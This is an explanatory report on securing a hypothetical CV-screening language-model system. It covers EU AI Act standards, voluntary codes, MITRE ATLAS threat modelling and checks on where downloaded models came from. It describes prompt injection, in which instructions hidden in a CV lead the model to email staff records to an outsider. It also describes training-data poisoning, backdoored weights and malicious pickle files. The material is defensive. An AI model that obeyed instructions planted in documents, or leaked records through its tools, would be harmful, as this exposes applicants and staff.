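By October 2026 only one standard, EN 18286, had completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the Commission cited the standard in October. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures and responsibilities a provider uses to control its work. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act. An employer that follows it gains no presumption that its model resists poisoned data or hostile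 CVs.

#### The draft on cybersecurity

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* (May 2026) was written to support Article 15(5). It is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. The draft covers organisational and technical security measures for high-risk systems throughout their life cycle, and aims to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure works. It does not cover conventional security requirements for the surrounding computers and networks, which still apply.

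Four principles govern how to read the draft:

1. It applies to high-risk systems, although organisations can also use it for others.
2. It addresses AI-specific cybersecurity risks and complements other measures. It does not replace requirements on matters such as data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights.
3. Security techniques for AI are still developing and are not equally mature for every type of system. A provider that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may choose an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.
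4. "It is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks." The measures aim at appropriate resilience and do not guarantee protection against every attack.

The third principle will matter to the employer because, as the evidence on backdoors showed, reliable tools for checking a large language model may not exist. The employer would then need to explain why it could not use a technique and what it did instead. This allowance is reasonable, but it could become an easy excuse if authorities do not read the justifications critically.

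The fourth principle is consistent with the NCSC's view that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Under this principle, compliance would depend on whether the protection was appropriate for the system and its use, so a successful attack would not by itself prove that a provider had broken the standard.

Under the draft, a provider first establishes the system's circumstances and the assets that matter for security, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then selects measures. For each of the five problems in Article 15(5), the draft has separate headings for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Later clauses cover testing, including resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and red-team exercises. They also address what testers should assume about an attacker's knowledge, which life-cycle events call for a test, and what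 counts as an acceptable result. The documentation clauses cover topics ranging from the threats identified to the instructions for use.

One clause covers threats to generative AI, including large language models, and it lacks the fivefold division. It is about a page long at most, while the measures against data poisoning take up roughly three. A short clause can still be good, and other clauses may well apply to language models too, but a provider mainly worried about an instruction hidden in a CV may need more specialised guidance.

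The draft's methods feed into the overall risk management that the AI Act already requires, rather than creating a separate system. Specialists at the 2022 CSET workshop similarly wanted organisations to extend their existing processes. An annex to the draft recommends including AI in an organisation's ordinary information-security management.

#### From draft to citation

National standards bodies collected comments on the draft in the summer of 2026. The German consultation ended on 15 July, according to Germany's standards institute, DIN (2026). In October, the European Parliament's briefing still described every standard except the one on quality management as under development. The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, but after two missed deadlines, that date is best treated as provisional.

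The final text of prEN 18282 might differ little from the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards that allows the organisations to skip the usual formal vote after a positive consultation and deal with comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, providers could be working to a standard with known weaknesses that have not yet been corrected.

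A published standard gives no presumption of compliance until it is cited. EN 18286 was cited about two and a half months after it was announced. A similar delay after January would leave providers of recruitment systems about eight months to apply the cybersecurity standard before December 2027. That is little time for an employer that finds it must replace its base model.

Access to the draft is also a difficulty because DIN sells it from €149.80, a small sum for a bank but inconvenient for anyone who only wants to know what the law may come to require. The wider standards process has also drawn criticism for its lack of openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked in November 2026 to improve transparency in how the standards organisations develop these documents.

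### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that other companies build products on. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

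Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under Article 15(5), a hiring system must withstand people who want to change its output, but the developer of a very capable model must also stop thieves from copying the weights and using them without safeguards.

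Providers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must demonstrate compliance in another adequate way. Under its sixth safety and security commitment, which covers cybersecurity, a signatory first defines which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It then implements measures to meet that goal, such as protecting unreleased weights and controlling who can access them.

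The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, because stealing the weaker model would give a criminal little that was not already available. A signatory's duty to guard the weights also ends once it publishes them. This is sensible when the danger is theft, but it does little to help a company that builds on the published model and wants to know whether somebody tampered with it.

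The code also includes a commitment on how providers allocate responsibility internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how to divide risk oversight, ownership, support and assurance among the people involved. These commitments do not give signatories the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

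The hypothetical employer has no duties under Article 55, and its base model may be too small for the article to cover. Even if the model's developer complied fully, the employer would still need to examine its own fine-tuned version.

### National penalties and rules for particular industries

Italy has gone further than the EU by bringing in criminal law. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that a decree in force since 30 September 2026 introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI systems. The AI Act's requirements for recruitment systems will not apply until fourteen months after that date. An employer in Italy would therefore need advice on which safeguards the decree already treats as required, and on who in the company could face prosecution.

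In the United States, several states have written laws for the developers of the most powerful models, including New York with its RAISE Act. These laws do not apply to an employer merely because it has fine-tuned a downloaded model to rank applicants.

Industry rules can apply to AI without mentioning it. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and test the systems behind its critical or important functions at least once a year. A fraud-detection model could easily support such a function, while an applicant-screening model probably would not. The law does not name poisoning or evasion, so a bank could run a thorough conventional test, find no way into its servers, and never check whether a criminal can disguise a fraudulent payment from its fraud-detection model.

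US rules for medical devices have a similar gap. A company seeking approval for a connected device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The list might include the library that runs a diagnostic model but not the source of the model's training data. In January 2025 the FDA tried to address this gap with draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which discusses data poisoning, evasion and model theft as threats that manufacturers should consider. Such guidance does not bind companies, but those that want quick approval have good reason to address these threats in their applications.

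### Voluntary baselines

An employer that wants to start before the EU's cybersecurity standard is ready can choose from several voluntary documents. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, developed the code into a technical specification and then a full European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard was published in December 2025 as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

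EN 304 223 contains thirteen principles in five phases. Each principle has more specific provisions, some of which apply readily to the screening system.

| Phase | Principles | Example for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Raise awareness of threats; design for security; assess threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility | Give the system only the database permissions it needs |
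| Secure development | Protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate | Re-run evaluations on the downloaded model and justify any use of a poorly documented one |
| Secure deployment | Communicate with users and affected parties | Tell recruiters about the system's limits and likely failures |
| Secure maintenance | Provide updates and mitigations; monitor behaviour | Keep logs and look for unexpected changes in the rankings |
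| Secure end of life | Dispose of data and models properly | Securely delete data and configuration details when retiring the system |

The standard assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model, and a system operator embeds it in an organisation and maintains it. The employer is both, so it cannot leave the developer's duties to the company that trained the base model. It is also a data custodian, because it controls the past applications used for fine-tuning. The standard defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by an AI system or its decisions. This definition fits applicants poorly, because their job prospects depend on the system's ranking.

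Throughout the document, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. System operators "shall" test a system before deployment and "should" use independent security testers with relevant skills. An employer could therefore follow the standard even if the team that built the system also tested it. For a hiring model that handles sensitive records, the recommendation is worth treating as a requirement.

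EN 304 223 covers newer threats more explicitly than Article 15(5), and its introduction names indirect prompt injection. Under the standard, developers are also expected to tell system operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators are expected to pass that information to users. The hypothetical employer's recruiters would learn that a CV might contain instructions to the model, and what to do if they suspect that it does. Like prEN 18282, the standard acknowledges that risk remains in AI systems even after an organisation applies controls.

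EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited it for that purpose. It is still useful in practice because its full text is free and a separate ETSI specification explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

NIST, the US agency that published the taxonomy of attacks, has been adapting its general security guidance to AI. Its *Cyber AI Profile*, issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first directly concerns the security of models. The framework is voluntary for private companies, which can use the profile to decide which security measures to take first.

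NIST is also preparing control overlays, which select and adjust measures from its catalogue of security controls for a particular kind of system. An August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The screening system would need parts of several, since it scores applicants, writes emails and acts on its own output. The overlays are probably most useful to US federal agencies, which already have to use the catalogue. A private employer that already organises its security around NIST's controls could add the relevant AI measures without adopting a new framework.

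## Deciding what to protect and from whom

A review of the screening system begins with a meeting that should produce a threat model, which is a written statement of what the employer wants to protect, from whom, and what each attacker can see and do. Testers later work from this document, and without it they would have to guess whether the employer worries most about applicants, insiders or suppliers.

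The best time to meet and decide what to protect is before anyone connects the model to real records. The NCSC advises organisations to build security into AI projects from inception, when it is easy to leave out a permission. Once recruiters rely on a feature, they will object to its removal. The organisation should review the document recording these decisions whenever the model gets a new tool, new weights or new training data.

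Five people should be able to answer most of the questions between them, provided that each comes prepared.

| Attendee | What to bring |
|---|---|
| Model builder | The base model's name and version, a description of the fine-tuning data, and the instructions given to the model |
| Security engineer | A network diagram and a list of the accounts that can reach each part of the system |
| Product owner | An account of what recruiters do with the rankings, and which functions they could live without |
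| Lawyer | The duties that apply to applicants' records and to hiring systems |
| Buyer | Contracts and a list of suppliers, including services that came bundled with something else |

In a small company, one person may hold two of these roles. The product owner needs the authority to drop a feature, because otherwise the group can only add safeguards around decisions others have already made.

### Assets and data flows

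The group first lists every asset whose theft, alteration or loss would harm the employer or its applicants. A conventional inventory of servers and databases would leave out several of them.

| Asset | In the screening system | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The public base model and the employer's fine-tuned version | Someone alters either one, or copies the fine-tuned version |
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights, if the employer fine-tuned that way instead of changing the whole model | Someone swaps the file |
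| Training data | Past applications and the decisions on them | Tampering or disclosure |
| System prompt | The employer's standing instructions, including its hiring criteria | An applicant reads the criteria and writes a CV to match |
| Retrieval index | A searchable store of CVs and job descriptions that supplies text to the model | Planted text waits there until a search finds it |
| Tool permissions | The right to query the personnel database and send emails | An attacker makes the system misuse them |

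Next, the group diagrams how data moves. A CV arrives through the upload form, and software extracts its text and passes it to the model. The model can query the personnel database, and its output goes to recruiters and the email server.

The group then marks every point where outside content enters. The upload form is obvious, but replies to the system's emails, the downloaded weights and the past applications are easier to overlook. Someone traces the line forward from each mark to see what it reaches. In this drawing, one line runs from a stranger's CV through the model to the personnel records and out through the email server, and the group should spend much of its time on that line.

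### Attackers and their access

Batzolis and colleagues distinguish four classes of attacker. External adversaries have no legitimate access, while insiders do. Supply-chain intermediaries, such as the operator of a model hub, control files on their way to the user. End users work through an interface the owner meant them to use. Applicants are mostly end users, even though the employer knows nothing about them. A firewall does little against them, so the employer must rely on checking inputs and limiting permissions.

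For each attacker, the group writes down a goal, access and means. One entry might describe an applicant who wants an interview, can upload a CV and see the reply, and can test wordings at home on the public base model. Another might describe a thief who wants staff records and whose only access is the same upload form.

Some attacks do not require machine-learning skill. Someone with a data scientist's password, for example, could replace a model's adapter. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes attackers' goals that a conventional assessment may overlook, such as slowing a system down or flooding it with false positives.

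Published attacks don't reliably show how much access attackers have in practice. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a 2023 survey by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, in which 32.8% of participants let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, and 25.1% gave them no access to data, model or outputs. Only 4.1% reported the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6% reported the access needed for a black-box attack.

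Researchers also assumed different levels of access to models and data than practitioners reported. Grosse and colleagues compared the practitioners' answers with earlier surveys of the literature. Most black-box evasion attacks in those surveys needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants allowed a number in that range. About 15% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, but participants tended to take either none of their data from public sources or a large part of it.

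The screening system shows how easily such answers can mislead. Strangers wrote nearly all of the applications in its training data, but if asked whether outsiders can reach that data, the employer would probably say no, as 71.6% of participants did. The employer's reliance on a third-party model is also common, since 48.1% of participants fine-tuned such models.

These figures are self-reported and cover only the channels that practitioners knew about. They also predate the wide use of agents, and the study did not include prompt injection among its six attacks. The figures give the employer good reason to check its own access settings instead of relying on a research paper's assumptions. Expertise elsewhere in the company does not remove the need to check, because participants' knowledge of AI security had no statistically significant relationship with how much access their systems gave.

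### Using MITRE ATLAS

A group that lists attacks from memory will miss some, so it can use ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, as a prompt. ATLAS is organised by tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how the attacker tries to achieve it), and it includes mitigations and case studies. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue now has monthly releases, so the group should record in its threat model which one it used.

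The group takes a line from its drawing and looks up each step. For the line from the CV to the email server, it would find at least three relevant techniques:

1. An attacker plants instructions through an application open to the public. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* includes instructions embedded in images, so the group should check whether the system reads scanned CVs.
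2. The instructions induce the model to reveal information. In MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage*, this can come from data sources connected to the model, which here include the personnel database.
3. The system sends the information out through one of its own tools. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* lists sending emails as one variant and points out that the action can look legitimate.

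Attackers may also look for agents with useful tools. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* gives the ability to send emails as an example, which is a good reason to put permissions on the asset list. For the conventional parts of an attack, such as a stolen password, the group can use ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of computer network intrusions. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends combining the two catalogues in one attack path.

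Mapping several attack paths can reveal a step they share. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In the screening system, many paths include an instruction hidden in a CV. Since the employer can't reliably stop the model from following such instructions, the email tool is a better place to block the path to the staff records.

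ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels: "feasible" for techniques shown in research, "demonstrated" for those that worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" for those used in a real incident. The grades help a group judge how likely a technique is to be used, but companies often don't disclose attacks, so a technique without a known incident may still be in use.

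The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks and for gaps in its coverage of agents. The gaps are probably smaller now, because Cunningham and Dotter report that a project that expanded coverage of agents and language models produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Cisco's other objection, that ATLAS does not prescribe controls, still matters. ATLAS's mitigations are general, and *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) notes that somebody must specify what evidence would show that a mitigation is in place.

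### Ranking the threats

The employer can't test everything equally, so the group has to rank the threats. The ATLAS catalogue doesn't provide a ranking. *CORTEX* (2025) describes it as a source of threat intelligence, not a scoring framework. A common method is to rate each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Threat | Likelihood (invented) | Impact (invented) | Score | Score without email permission |
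|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a CV makes the system email staff records to an outsider | 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| An applicant rewords a CV or hides text in it to raise its rank | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| A recruiter talks the system into showing salaries | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| An insider alters past decisions in the training data | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| A coaching firm imitates the ranking by submitting invented CVs | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
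| The downloaded model contains a backdoor that favours certain CVs | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the employer removes the permission to send emails, the likelihood of the top threat falls from 3 to 1. Its score drops to 5 and it moves from first place to fifth, although nobody has changed the model. Its likelihood is not zero, because the system may have another way to send data out. MITRE's entry on exfiltration also mentions creating documents and updating customer records, so the security engineer should check every remaining tool. Manipulated rankings become the main concern.

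The employer could instead let the system draft emails for a recruiter to approve. According to Mondaq's summary of an OECD report, the 25 organisations interviewed generally required human approval for high-impact actions by agents, such as making payments or deleting data. Approval helps only if the recruiter reads the drafts. If recruiters approve them 200 at a time, the group might set the likelihood at 2, giving a score of 10 and putting the threat in second place.

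Scoring is useful mainly because people have to state their assumptions and can disagree about something specific. The scores aren't measurements, so a 15 doesn't mean three times the danger of a 5. A one-point difference can also change which threat ranks first. If the security engineer had given the email threat a likelihood of 2 from the start, manipulated rankings would have come first even with the permission in place.

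The backdoor's low score is the least reliable in the table because nobody has examined the downloaded model yet. Its likelihood of 1 mostly reflects a lack of evidence either way. The group should record its confidence beside each rating and treat low confidence as a reason to test.

Multiplying likelihood by impact can also hide a rare disaster, since a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 give the same score as a constant but trivial nuisance. A sensible rule is to examine every threat with an impact of 5, whatever its score. The group must also decide whose losses count as impact. If poisoned training data leads a hiring model to mark down graduates of one college, the employer might lose little for years while those graduates miss out on jobs.

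### How scoping goes wrong

A ranking covers only the systems the group knew about. Suppose a recruiter finds the approved system slow and pastes CVs into a consumer chatbot to get summaries. The applicants' details have left the company by a route that isn't on the drawing. Security specialists call this shadow AI, the use of AI outside an organisation's approved systems and processes.

The NCSC warned about shadow AI on 7 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the agency said the problem can emerge when security policies don't meet business needs and staff adopt new services before their employer has assessed them. Agents increase the risk because an attacker who exploits one could gain all the data and privileges it legitimately held.

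Estimates of shadow AI use vary. Microsoft research cited by the NCSC found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and that 51% did so every week. TechRadar's *More than half of employees are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports a figure of 55% from the security company KnowBe4. Both companies sell products to employers worried about this problem, so their figures call for some caution. But even if 55% is the better estimate, it is unsafe to assume that no recruiter uses unapproved tools.

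The NCSC advises organisations to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it, since they can't block every tool. It also advises them to let staff talk openly about what they want to use. The product owner could therefore ask recruiters before the session which tools they use, and make clear that nobody will get into trouble for answering. An approved tool for summarising CVs might do more good than a ban.

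Components inside the approved system can also be overlooked. Smith and Ingram describe a flaw in LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software, in which a component for mathematical problems let attackers run code of their choice. A group whose drawing showed only a "language model" would not have considered that component. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets and software, makes such omissions less likely. Old copies also need to be listed. Batzolis and colleagues found that most frameworks they compared, including ATLAS, have no stage for retiring a system, so last year's adapter could sit forgotten on a server.

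Templates cause a different failure. A team can copy the ATLAS catalogue into a spreadsheet and tick every row, even though Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends ATLAS partly because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. A template from a company that sells access to a secret model might also put theft of the weights first, which makes little sense for a base model that anyone can download, and might leave out hostile CVs.

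Grosse and colleagues similarly consider the words "where appropriate" in the AI Act crucial, because not every attack applies to every system. The employer may therefore drop a threat, but it should write down why. "Applicants never see their scores" is an adequate reason to give little time to membership inference by applicants. Anyone who later proposes showing applicants their scores can then see from the record that the threat model needs another look.

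## Checking where models, data and software came from

In the employer's threat model, a backdoor in the downloaded model scored low mainly because nobody had examined the file. A reviewer needs to establish what the file is and who has handled it before testing how the model behaves. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that open models carry significant supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. Researchers have studied corrupted training data extensively, but Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that an attacker can also alter the training code, compromise a library used in training, upload a modified model or break into the hub that distributes it.

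In October, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on managing the risks of open-weight models. The provider of a closed model often supplies safeguards and monitoring, whereas a company that runs an open-weight model may have to supply its own. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the paper's advice to "establish provenance before behavior". A repackaged copy may lack the original developer's safeguards, and fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken them without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks. An accuracy test could therefore miss the change. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models and has an interest in their spread, but following this advice makes the models more work to adopt.

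The employer can check its download in seven steps: confirm the publisher, inspect the file format, verify the hash and signature, scan the file, load it in isolation, record it in an AI bill of materials, and lock the version. Nobody should open the file in a machine-learning program before the isolated load.

### Confirming the publisher

Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, hosts more than two million of them. An impostor can choose an account name one letter away from a famous one, so the safest way to find the right account is to follow a link from the developer's website. A high download count is weaker evidence that an account is the right one, because many popular files come from third parties who repackaged someone else's model.

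Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out that a publisher's name identifies who released a model but not necessarily everything it was built from. Even a model from the right account may be a fine-tuned version of another company's model or a combination of several models. The reviewer should trace these earlier models as far back as the documentation allows and note where the records end.

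Buyers sometimes use the publisher's country as a shortcut for checking a model's origins. The country helps determine which laws apply and whom to hold accountable, but Cisco warns that it does not establish technical independence. F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security worry that most developers of Chinese open-weight models do not disclose their training data. They add that models from other countries also have security limitations.

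### File formats that can run code

To share a trained model, a developer saves its weights and layers to a file, and the recipient's program rebuilds the model from that file. Python, the language most machine-learning developers use, has a built-in module for this called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the original objects, and one kind of instruction makes Python call a named function. An attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it when the recipient loads the file. The attack doesn't depend on a bug in Python, and the model may work normally afterwards.

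Attackers have already tried this on public hubs. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026) links to reports by two security companies, JFrog and ReversingLabs, of malicious models on Hugging Face. JFrog's 2024 report described models that targeted the data scientists who loaded them. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), issued with agencies from seven other countries, cites research showing that people were still uploading malicious model files in 2025 and that the platforms' checks missed them. If the employer's data scientist loaded such a file on a work laptop, the attacker could reach the past applications before the screening system had processed any new CVs.

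Safer formats remove some or all of the instructions. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the options in five widely used machine-learning frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build models.

| Format or setting | What the file contains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle without restrictions | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Loading can run an attacker's code |
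| PyTorch, "weights only" | Pickle restricted to arrays of numbers and simple values | The model's structure must come from elsewhere, often as code |
| Keras, "safe mode" | A description of the whole model, plus its weights | Flaws in the loader can let code through |
| Skops | A description of the whole model, with unfamiliar components marked for approval | The user may approve a malicious component |
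| ONNX | A graph built from a limited set of operations | Converters do not support many older types of model |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, plus weights | The design allows a file to run an attacker's code |

Many open-weight language models also come in safetensors, a format that holds only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. The employer should choose the safetensors version if the developer offers it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that secure formats rarely have significant downsides.

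A complete model needs more than a file of numbers, however, and users like to load everything at once. Digregorio and colleagues examined features that promised both convenience and security. They found six previously unknown flaws, including the first officially recorded vulnerabilities in Keras's safe mode. Each flaw let a model file run code of the attacker's choice. Even a file written in a plain data format such as JSON can cause code to run, though developers had often assumed it could not. The loader builds working components from the description in the file, so an attacker can look for a description that makes it build something dangerous.

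Digregorio and colleagues conclude that no file format can guarantee secure loading, but some formats are riskier than others. Unrestricted pickle runs code by design, whereas an attack on Keras's safe mode depends on a bug that its developers can fix. The employer therefore needs to choose the format carefully and keep the loading software up to date. The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that reassuring labels strongly influenced how secure people felt, so a reviewer should ask which setting a data scientist used and not accept "it was in safe mode" as sufficient.

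### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash is a short string of characters computed from every byte of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a modern method nobody can realistically construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the employer's copy matches the one the developer published, the copy is identical to the developer's file. But an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash, so the employer should get the hash from somewhere else.

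A digital signature ties the hash to a person or organisation. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a system for signing software, hashes a file and then signs the hash. Publishers traditionally had to guard a secret signing key for years. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that soon expires, and a public log records the signing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can check a signature against that log.

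A valid signature proves that the named signer signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. The employer still has to check that the signer is the developer it expected, because a criminal can sign a malicious model under another name. The signature also does not prove that the model behaves safely, because a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still produce a valid signature. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source software security, adds that a hub gives no indication that an uploaded model matches what its developer meant to train.

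Testing has the opposite limitation. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The employer needs both to check where an artifact came from and to test how it behaves.

Signing models is becoming easier. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that OpenSSF, Google and Sigstore developed a specification for signing models and brought it to NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's hub, Kaggle. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a July 2026 study of how companies load models onto their servers, notes that enforcing signatures at download is still manual. A signature gives no protection unless it is checked, so the employer's installation script should verify it and stop if the check fails.

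Many models have no signature. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. An organisation can still compute a hash on the day it downloads the model and check the file against it later. This will reveal any change made after the download, but not one made before.

#### Compressed copies

Even a signed model may reach users in an unsigned form. People who run language models on modest hardware usually download a compressed copy, often made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether an outsider could verify such copies by repeating the compression and comparing the results byte for byte. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for compressed models, 198 contained a model file, and none of those recorded everything needed to repeat the compression.

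The zero is less alarming than it sounds, because the GGUF format has no field for some of the details needed to reproduce a file, such as the settings used to build the compression program. Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information alone, but after they worked out two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. The copies were therefore probably genuine, but their publishers had not given users enough information to confirm it.

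A third party's signature on the compressed file would prove only who made it, because somebody who inserted a backdoor during compression could also sign the result. The employer can avoid this problem by downloading the developer's signed, full-precision weights and compressing them itself. It should then test the compressed version, because some tampered models become harmful only once compressed.

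### Reading a scanner's result

A scanner searches a model file for known malware and for suspicious instructions. According to Digregorio and colleagues, Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every upload, checks pickle files for suspicious modules and uses two outside scanning services. Kaggle does not publicly document malware or pickle scans of the models its users contribute. The employer should run its own scan and know which of these checks the hub has done.

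Suppose that 1 model file in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These rates are invented, but they show why a flag is easy to misread. Out of a million files, the scanner would flag 95 of the 100 malicious files and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged files would be malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
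|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged files are malicious, or about 1 in 106. The scanner is accurate, but clean files are so common that even a low error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

A reviewer should treat a flag as a reason to stop and investigate, but it is not proof of an attack or yet grounds to accuse the publisher. The flag raises the chance that the file is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 106, which is too high to ignore on a computer with access to personnel records. The easiest response is often to get the same model in a format that cannot contain code. If there is no such version, someone who understands the format should read the instructions that triggered the flag and look for anything that doesn't belong in a file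 of weights, such as a function that runs system commands.

A second scanner would help if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were fully independent, about 47% of the files that both scanners flagged would be malicious. Real scanners often look for the same patterns, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

A flag's reliability also depends on who published the file. If 1 in 100 files from unknown accounts were malicious, about half of the same scanner's flags on those files would be correct. A reviewer who skipped the earlier check of the publisher would not know which situation applied.

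In this example, an unflagged file has about a 1 in 198,000 chance of being malicious, roughly a twentieth of the original risk. That figure assumes that attackers keep using methods the scanner recognises 95% of the time. But an attacker can run a publicly available scanner and adjust the file until it passes. F5 Labs therefore warns against treating a hub's scan as a guarantee of safety. Because these scanners look for code, they are also likely to miss a backdoor in the weights.

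### Loading the model in isolation

The security engineer should first load the model on a computer that holds nothing worth stealing, such as passwords or applicants' records, and has no connection to the employer's network or the internet. The engineer watches whether the model tries to open a connection, start another program or read files outside its own folder. A language model that only turns text into text doesn't need to do any of these.

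If the model comes only as a pickle file, the data scientist can load it there, save the weights in safetensors and move only the new file to the employer's network. This removes the pickle instructions but does not repair tampered weights.

Isolation mainly limits the damage if the previous four checks missed something. It cannot prove that a file is harmless, because malicious code may wait for a certain date or check whether it has internet access before acting. The employer can keep part of the protection permanently by blocking the finished system's server from contacting any address it does not need.

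### Keeping a bill of materials and fixing versions

The results of these checks belong in the AI bill of materials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep one alongside the software bill of materials that many already have. It also recommends choosing models whose developers list their training data sources and known limitations in a similar document.

| Component | Origin | How the employer identifies it | Unresolved |
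|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer's Hugging Face account | Exact version, hash and verified signature | The developer does not disclose the training data |
| Adapter | The employer's data scientist | Hash taken after fine-tuning | Two former staff may still have write access |
| Past applications | Personnel database | Export date and hash | Outsiders wrote the text |
| Prompt template | Supplied with the base model, then edited | Hash of the edited file | Nobody has reviewed the original |
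| Wrapper code | Public example on a code-sharing site | Exact version | No signature |
| Loading library | Public software index | Exact version and hash | None known |

The last column helps keep the list accurate, since a bill of materials in which every component looks satisfactory is more likely to mean that someone rushed the form than that the system is secure. Disclosure alone is also weak evidence because the supplier can leave something out, so Cisco suggests combining it with technical checks in proportion to the risk. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a conventional software list shows what a package contains but not which site delivered it, so the employer should record the site too.

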